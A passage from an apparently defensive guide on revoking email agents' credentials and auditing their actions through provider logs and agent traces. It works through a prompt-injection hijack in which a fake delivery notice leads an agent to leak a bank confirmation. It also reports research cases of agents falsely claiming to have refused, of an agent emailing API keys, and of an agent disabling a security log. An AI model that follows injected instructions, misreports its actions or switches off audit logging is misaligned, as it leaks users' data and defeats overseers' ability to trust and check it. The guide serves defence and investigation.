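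Refresh tokens can also expire. Google's stop working after six months without use, according to *Revoke refresh token through api*, a thread on a Google developer forum. Microsoft's normally last 90 days, but each use brings a new one, so an agent that checks mail every night may never reach the limit. Microsoft doesn't cancel the old refresh token when it issues the new one, so a thief who copied last week's token can still use it.

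The user's permission is separate from the token. Notebookcheck reports that when a Google token expires from lack of use, the permission stays in the account, and the app works again without a new consent screen. If the accountant changes her password to get rid of an agent and later clicks "reconnect" out of habit, she may give the agent the same access again. To end the permission, she has to remove the agent from her account's list of connected apps.

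### What outlives every cancellation

Revocation makes the provider refuse new requests. It doesn't undo requests the provider has already carried out, and some of those have continuing effects.

If a hijacked agent with access to the mailbox's settings created a rule or filter that forwards any message containing "invoice", the forwarding will continue after every token is revoked, until someone finds the rule or filter and deletes it.

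Whether revocation stops a scheduled message depends on where the message is waiting. If it is in the agent software's own queue, revocation blocks it, because the software needs a credential to send it. If the agent has already handed it to the provider with a later delivery time, the provider will probably still send it on schedule. The accountant should check her scheduled or outgoing mail for these messages.

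Nobody can recall mail that a thief has copied. The agent's developer may also hold copies, and the accountant would have to ask it to delete them.

The agent's memory can outlast the credential too. Akhond and colleagues note that OpenClaw keeps state across sessions and that stored memory can carry information from one interaction to the next. A hostile email might get the agent to remember that a supplier has "new bank details". If the accountant then revokes the credential and gives the same agent a new one, the agent may repeat the false details next week without reading the email again.

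Revoking access to the mailbox doesn't end an intruder's access to other accounts, which is the most serious remaining risk. If an intruder used a reset link to take over the firm's payroll account, the mail provider can't cancel that account's new password or login session. Microsoft similarly says that once an app using its login service has issued its own session, only the app can end it.

### A suspicious message at 10:00

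Suppose the accountant uses Gmail, and at 10:00 a message arrives that appears to come from a supplier. It asks the agent to include its "connection details" in the reply, and the agent does. The leaked secret could be an app password, or it could be an access token with `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` that Google issued at 9:40 and that expires at 10:40. In the access token case, the agent's refresh token is on a different machine and doesn't leak.

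| Time | App password | Scoped access token |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The thief logs in over IMAP and starts copying the archive. | The thief starts copying it through the Gmail API. |
| 10:06 | The thief requests a password reset from the payroll service, uses the link and deletes the email. | The thief does the same, but can't delete the email. |
| 10:10 | The accountant notices the strange reply in her sent mail. | She notices the reply and the payroll reset. |
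| 10:11 | She tells the agent to stop, and it does. The thief continues. | The same happens. |
| 10:12 | She closes the agent software. The thief continues. | The same happens. |
| 10:14 | She deletes the app password. The thief can't log in again, but an open connection might last a little longer. | She removes the agent's access. The stolen token might work until 10:40. |
| 10:16 | She changes her account password as a precaution. | She changes her account password, and Google cancels the access token. |
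| 10:18 | She checks for forwarding, filters and unfamiliar connected apps. | She does the same, though this token couldn't have changed any settings. |
| 10:22 | She starts checking every account that uses this address for recovery, and finds the payroll takeover only when she reaches it. | She goes straight to the payroll service, recovers the account and ends its open sessions. |

Google's exception for IMAP sessions doesn't help the thief with the token, because these two scopes don't work over IMAP.

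The thief has access for about the same time in both versions because the accountant reacts quickly. If she had been in a meeting until 15:00, the thief would have had five hours of access with the app password, while the access token would have expired at 10:40. The access token would lose this advantage if the thief had also copied the refresh token and the client secret.

On Exchange Online, a user who changes her own password might not cut off an agent running on a server, because the agent keeps its refresh token. If an administrator revokes her sessions at 10:14, a stolen access token that supports continuous access evaluation (CAE) should stop working by 10:29. An ordinary access token that expires at 10:40 should keep working until then.

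### Preparing to cut an agent off

An agent's access is easier to revoke if the agent has its own credential. If the accountant uses one app password for both her agent and her office scanner, she may hesitate to delete it, because the scanner will stop working too. On Microsoft, a separate account for the agent is better still, because "Revoke sessions" cancels the refresh tokens of every app a user has connected. Using it on the accountant's own account would also log out her phone and laptop.

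The firm also needs an inventory of its agents' credentials, because nobody can revoke a credential they have forgotten. For each agent, it should record the mailbox, the kind of credential, its scopes, where the secret is stored, the page for revoking it, and the agent's owner. Without a named owner, an agent that a former employee connected may keep running because everyone assumes someone else needs it. Scott-Railton and colleagues advise organisations to find out which of their services allow app passwords and to disable those passwords except where someone needs one.

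Expiry dates can end access that the inventory missed. The draft proposal *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2025) distinguishes a time limit on the user's permission from the timeout of a refresh token. A user might set a time limit when the data is sensitive or when they don't know how long they will use the app. Microsoft's 90 days and Google's six months are timeouts, which an agent in regular use keeps resetting. Until providers offer a fixed end date, the accountant can put one in her calendar and remove the agent's access that day unless she still needs it.

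A small firm should rehearse the shutdown, at least to find out who has the authority to do it. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026) records that in June 2026 Microsoft added instructions for revoking a user's access in its admin centre. The administrator clears "Account enabled" and then clicks "Revoke sessions". IBM recommends preparing a policy that blocks access and leaving it unassigned until an incident, then applying it to the affected user and revoking their sessions. Revoking the sessions matters because Microsoft warns that a policy change alone can take up to a day to reach Exchange.

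During the rehearsal, the administrator can measure how long the mail provider takes to first refuse the agent after the click that revokes its access, and use that time to replace some of the assumptions in the table. A quiet afternoon is best for the rehearsal, because Exchange typically takes another 35 to 40 minutes to recognise a disabled account after it is enabled again.

After a real incident, the order of the steps matters.

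1. Cancel the agent's credential at the provider. This stops both a hijacked agent and a thief, once any delay has passed.
2. End the agent's process, but don't delete its files, because they may show what it did.
3. Change the account password and, on Microsoft, revoke the user's sessions, in case the intruder has another way in.
4. Remove unfamiliar forwarding rules, filters, scheduled messages, app passwords and connected apps.
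5. Recover other accounts that use the mailbox for password resets. If the accountant does this before step 4, a forwarding rule could send the new reset links to the attacker.
6. Warn anyone who received a false message. If it contained bank details, do this by phone as soon as someone is free, without waiting for the earlier steps.
7. Restore deleted mail, and clear or inspect the agent's memory before giving it a new credential.

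## Audit logs: what a record of an agent's email must show

After the accountant cuts off an agent that sent a strange email, she still has to find out why the email was sent. If the agent made a mistake, she can correct its rules. If someone hijacked the agent, she needs to find the hostile message. If a thief used its credential, she needs to check every account that relies on her address.

She has two kinds of record to work from. The agent software keeps the agent trace, and the mail provider keeps the provider log, which lists logins, messages read and messages sent.

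### Six questions about one email

| Question | Provider log | Agent trace |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the agent? | The user who granted access, if the agent uses OAuth | Who typed the request |
| Which credential acted? | The app, if it uses OAuth | A label for the credential, if the software saves one |
| What had the agent read? | Which messages the provider released, on some plans | Which text reached the model |
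| Why did it send the email? | No | The request, the text it read and the model's stated reason |
| Who approved the email? | No | The person or rule, if the approval gate records it |
| What left the mailbox? | Yes | Only what the software tried to send |

An audit needs both the provider's log and the agent's trace. If the agent software fetches 20 messages and passes only three to the model, the provider's log would list all 20. If the agent repeats something from its memory, the provider would have no read to record. The trace misses anything a thief does without using the agent.

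In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe attacks their IBM team carried out in 2025 on two commercial agent products. The products didn't always log the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. Ordinary monitoring also failed to flag the malicious activity, because that activity came from trusted internal services instead of outside addresses.

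### What Google records

Gmail's log records events such as sending, viewing and forwarding a message. According to Google's *Gmail log events*, an entry can show the message ID, subject, recipient and IP address, and the name and OAuth client ID of the app that acted. Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery*, which covers logs exported to Google's data-analysis service, also lists an event for an application that accessed a message on a user's behalf.

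*Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced that Gmail's log would record when Google's assistant, Gemini, reads a message. The announcement mentions only Gemini, so a firm should test whether another company's agent leaves the same kind of entry.

A second log covers OAuth tokens. According to Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events*, an entry names an app, the method it called and the user it acted for. The administrator might therefore see that "Supplier Agent" fetched a message for the accountant, but would probably need the Gmail log to find out which message. A third log, described in Google's *Access Evaluation log events*, shows the scopes an app received.

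Gmail's log also has a field called "By an agent". Google's *Workspace Studio log events* explains that the agent details currently cover only flows, which are automations that users build in Workspace Studio. So if the accountant's agent comes from another company, "false" in this field doesn't mean that a person acted.

Even for flows, Google's pages are not quite consistent. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) says that the records of emails sent by new flows will include a flow identifier, but the Gmail log page excludes "message delivery events" from this. The log may record sending and delivery as separate entries, which would explain the difference. An administrator can check by having a new flow send a test email and looking at its log entries.

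### What Microsoft records

Microsoft Purview, the company's compliance service, contains the audit log for Exchange Online. Its most useful entry for reads is `MailItemsAccessed`, which covers IMAP and POP as well as the web interfaces that agents use. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access:

- **Bind** is access to an individual message. The record gives the message's ID, and Exchange combines all such accesses within two minutes into one record.
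- **Sync** is a bulk download by the desktop version of Outlook. Exchange records only the folder, so investigators have to assume that the intruder has every message in it.

Suppose the accountant's agent opens a supplier's question and a bank confirmation within a minute. Exchange writes one record with two message IDs. If the agent opens both again half an hour later, from the same IP address and in the same session, Exchange treats the repeat accesses as duplicates and doesn't log them. The log can therefore show which messages the agent accessed, but not how often.

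Microsoft designed the access record mainly to help a firm show that an intruder did not reach a particular email. Without it, the accountant might have to treat all 40,000 messages as exposed. The record can show that a message was accessed, but this doesn't prove that anyone read it.

For outgoing mail, Exchange has a separate `Send` action. Microsoft's message trace, which follows delivery and lists recipients, goes back up to 90 days.

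| Record | How long the provider keeps it | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail log events | 6 months | Workspace licences that include audit logs; the fuller investigation tool needs certain editions |
| Google OAuth log events | 6 months | Records of API calls need Enterprise Plus or one of several other editions |
| Google email log search | 30 days | Google Workspace |
| Microsoft `MailItemsAccessed` | 180 days with standard auditing, or a year with an E5 licence | On by default with E3 and E5 |

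A personal Gmail account has no administrator console, so its owner can't search any of the Google logs in the table. A small firm should check which logs its plan includes before an incident, since it can't recover events that the provider never recorded.

According to Google, Gmail log events normally appear within a couple of minutes, but OAuth log events can take a few hours. An investigator who looks too early could wrongly conclude that an app made no requests.

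### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

The best-known case of an intruder being exposed by a record of which messages were read predates the current wave of email agents. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read mail at about two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key that let it forge access tokens, so it didn't need to log in as its victims.

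The State Department's security team noticed `MailItemsAccessed` records with an application ID that didn't normally open the department's mailboxes. The team reported this to Microsoft, which found the wider intrusion. CISA and the FBI wrote in their advisory that they knew of no other audit record that would have revealed the activity. The intruders were reading mail, so a log of sent messages would have shown nothing unusual.

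At the time, an organisation needed a premium licence to see these records. Microsoft promised wider access after the intrusion, but *MailItemsAccessed Woes* (Hudak, 2024) still described the records as a premium feature in February 2024. Microsoft now includes them in standard auditing.

Security teams can automate the check that caught the group. Elastic's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* describes a rule that raises an alert when an application not on a list of known ones opens a message. detection.fyi reproduces the rule under the same title and cites CISA's advisory.

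A rule like this would flag a new agent the first time it opened the accountant's mail. But once the firm adds the agent to the list, someone who steals its token will appear under the same application ID and won't trigger the alert, so the firm would also have to watch for unfamiliar IP addresses.

### An agent that looks like its owner

It is difficult to work out who or what performed an action when a program acts through someone else's account. For example, Afi, a backup service, impersonates Google Workspace users to copy their data, so Google's log shows those users downloading files. An administrator can still identify Afi by its application ID.

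An agent that uses an app password has no OAuth client ID, and Google's list of Gmail log fields doesn't include app password names. Even if the accountant named hers "supplier agent", that name apparently won't appear in the log beside the emails the agent sends.

The next table lists the traces that different senders would probably leave in Gmail if the agent runs on the accountant's office computer. These traces are inferred from Google's field descriptions.

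| Who sent the email | Route | IP address | OAuth client ID | Entry in the agent trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant, in a browser | Web | Office | None | No |
| The accountant, in a desktop mail program with an app password | Mail protocol | Office | None | No |
| The agent, with an app password | Mail protocol | Office | None | Yes |
| A thief, with the agent's app password | Mail protocol | Usually elsewhere | None | No |
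| The agent, with a token | API | Office | The agent's | Yes |
| A thief, with the agent's token | API | Usually elsewhere | The agent's | No |

Google can't tell the accountant's mail program from her agent, so only the agent's trace can show which of them sent an email. If the trace has no entry for an email and she doesn't remember writing it, she can't easily tell whether a thief sent it or the agent sent it and the trace is incomplete.

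Login records don't help much, because Google generally leaves logins from email programs out of its user log, apart from certain programmatic ones. Reads may also go unrecorded. The Gmail log has a download event for programs that use POP3, but Google doesn't describe a similar event for IMAP, which an agent is more likely to use.

An OAuth token is much better for attribution than an app password, although it identifies the app and not whoever holds the token. A firm that has to use an app password can run the agent on a server with its own fixed IP address, so that a reviewer can tell the agent's emails from the accountant's. Giving the agent a separate email address makes them even easier to tell apart.

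With either credential, the agent software should save the ID of every message it sends. An investigator can then match the trace to the provider log one message at a time.

### When the agent says it refused

An agent's own account of what it did can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash reported that a secret was gone while the email containing it was still on the server.

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave the OpenClaw agent 117 harmful instructions, three times with each of six models, and inspected the computer before and after each conversation. One automated judge then assessed the agent's final answer, and another assessed what had happened on the machine.

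In one case, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to email part of OpenClaw's configuration to an outside address. It sent the message, which contained an access token and several API keys. The agent's final answer said, "I'll refuse any request that moves private credentials to an external party." It had also written that it wouldn't carry out such requests "again", which suggests it was acknowledging that it had complied. But someone who saw only the promise to refuse could easily think that nothing had left the computer.

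In 2.87% to 4.84% of cases, depending on the model, the agents appeared to refuse an instruction they had carried out. They claimed success when nothing had happened in 4.56% to 6.02%. These figures are approximate because the judge of the agents' answers was wrong about 4% of the time in a sample that people checked, which is close to the rates it was helping to measure. All the instructions were harmful, so the figures don't predict how often the accountant's agent would misreport a reply to a supplier.

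Whatever the exact rate, the case of the emailed keys shows why a trace should contain more than the model's account of its work. The software should record the tool call and the provider's response. It should also save the model's stated reason as an unverified claim, since this may help an investigator.

### A record of one message

Suppose the accountant's agent uses Gmail with the `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` scopes. On 10 March she asks it to answer the latest supplier question, and that afternoon she finds an email she doesn't recognise in her sent mail. The invented record below combines Google's logs with the agent trace.

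| Field | Value | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0310-17 | Agent software |
| Request | The accountant, 10:40:02: "Answer the latest supplier question" | Agent software |
| Authorisation | Her OAuth grant of 12 January, with both scopes | Google |
| Credential | The agent's client ID, and a label for the token but not the token itself | Google and agent software |
| Model and instructions | The model's version, and version 14 of the system prompt | Agent software |
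| Messages read | The paper supplier's question about invoice 2214; a "delivery notice" from `notice@mail-status.example`; the bank confirmation of 3 March | Agent software |
| Proposed action | 10:41:07, `send_email` to `test@mail-status.example`, quoting the bank confirmation | Agent software |
| Stated reason | "Completing the delivery test before replying" | Agent software, from the model |
| Approval | No person; rule 2 allowed the email because it had no attachment | Approval gate |
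| Provider's response | Accepted, with a message ID | Agent software |
| Message sent | 10:41:09, same message ID, one outside recipient, sent through the API from the office IP address | Google |

For "messages read", the software needs to save the exact text the model received. In one test, Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions inside an empty link on GitHub. People saw only blank space, but the agent read the raw text, including the instructions. Email formatting can hide text similarly, so a screenshot of the delivery notice might look harmless even if it contained hidden instructions.

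### Reconstructing the hijack

The accountant's administrator can work backwards from the email.

1. **Confirm that it left.** Google's log shows that the email went out at 10:41:09 under the agent's client ID. The accountant therefore didn't type it in her browser, but a thief with the token could have sent it.
2. **Find it in the trace.** The same message ID appears in run 0310-17, and the IP address is the office's. This points to the agent. If the trace had no such entry, theft would be the better explanation.
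3. **Find the source of the address.** `test@mail-status.example` isn't in the accountant's request, the system prompt or the supplier's question. It first appears in the delivery notice.
4. **Check the notice's claim.** The notice says that replies to suppliers are failing. Gmail records messages that bounce, and the log contains none from that morning.
5. **Check the approval.** Nobody saw the email before it left. The rule looked for attachments and missed a bank confirmation pasted into the text.
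6. **Look for more.** The administrator searches both records for the same address, then goes through everything the agent did after it read the notice.

The evidence strongly suggests a hijack, because the notice contained a false claim and the address, but it doesn't prove that the notice caused the model's decision. The developer could test this by switching off sending and repeating the run several times with the notice and several times without it.

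The record also shows the extent of the leak. If the search in step 6 finds nothing else, the accountant can tell her managing director that only one bank confirmation left the mailbox. From the provider log alone, she would know that the agent had sent an email to a stranger, but not which instruction it had followed or whether that instruction was still in her inbox.

### Protection against alteration

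Anyone who can edit a record can hide what they did, including an agent that can run commands. Zhang and colleagues told an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro to stop the service that writes its computer's security log. The agent stopped the service, confirmed that the log was off, and explained how to keep it off after a restart.

The firm's administrators can't delete entries in Google's own logs or change how long Google keeps them. A hijacked agent with full access to the accountant's mailbox therefore can't erase the record of an email by deleting the email. Deleting the email can still hamper an investigation, because the Gmail log search covers only messages that nobody has deleted from the trash.

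The agent trace needs similar protection. The software should send each entry to a separate system immediately, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or remove them. It should also record each proposed email before submitting it, so that if the program crashes or someone stops it halfway through, the trace will show an attempt without a result.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data gives a different string. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

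hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. If someone later changes the recipient in entry 17, the recomputed hashes for that entry and all later ones will no longer match the stored hashes.

An intruder who controls the whole trace could recalculate every hash, so the firm has to keep a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't reach, for example by sending the latest one to another system every hour. The hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false from the start, which is another reason to compare the trace with the provider log.

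### What the law requires

The accountant's firm should keep these records for practical reasons, but it may have no legal duty to keep an agent trace. The EU AI Act's three articles on logging apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require its provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months.

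The EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates is probably high-risk, while one that answers questions about invoices probably isn't. Google's six-month Gmail log wouldn't be enough for the recruitment agent, because the Act's logging duty covers the events that the AI system itself generates.

These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which amends the Act, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates.

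US rules on keeping business email vary by industry. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer must keep its business communications for at least three years, and an email from its AI agent seems to count just as an employee's would. The broker-dealer must store electronic records so that nobody can alter them, or in a system that preserves every change. It is less clear whether the rule also covers the model's reasoning or a draft that was never sent.

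The security rules under HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, require organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. Organisations must keep certain compliance documents for six years, but HIPAA sets no general retention period for emails. An organisation usually has to report a breach unless it can show that there is little chance anyone compromised the information, and access records can help it show this.

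In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise AI agents. The paper also covers how to link an agent's actions to its identity in logs. The centre was seeking comments on a possible project, and the paper imposes no requirements.

### What to keep, and who can read it

A full trace is useful because it contains the text that steered the agent, but this means it also copies the email the agent reads. If a search brings up the colleague's letter about sick leave, the letter goes into the trace and stays there after she deletes the email. The colleague may never find out. Where EU data protection law applies, the firm needs a reason to keep such text and shouldn't keep it after that reason no longer applies.

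The firm could log only message IDs and hashes. An investigator would use the ID to find the email in the mailbox and the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. This keeps the colleague's letter out of the log, but if the attacker deletes the hostile message, the investigator can't recover its text from the hash.

Workspace customers with Vault, Google's archiving service, can instead rely on its retention rules to preserve emails. Google's *How retention works* describes rules that keep mail for a set time, so that investigators can still access an email after a user deletes it. The trace then needs only the ID and the hash. The archive is still sensitive, and it keeps far more than the agent read.

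A reasonable compromise for a small firm is to keep the full text for 30 days and the IDs, hashes, recipients and approvals for a year. Most hijacks that leave a strange email should be discovered within the first month. If a supplier disputes a payment promise much later, the firm would have to rely on the remaining record and the sent email. Google deletes its Gmail log after six months, so the firm would also need to export it. Google says customers can share Workspace logs with Google Cloud and set their own retention period there.

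The software should remove passwords, tokens, login codes and reset links before it saves anything. It can't recognise every secret, so the firm also has to restrict who can open the trace. Google's investigation tool lets a firm switch off administrators' access to message content or make them give a reason for their actions. The accountant's firm could apply the same controls to the trace, and log each time someone opens it.
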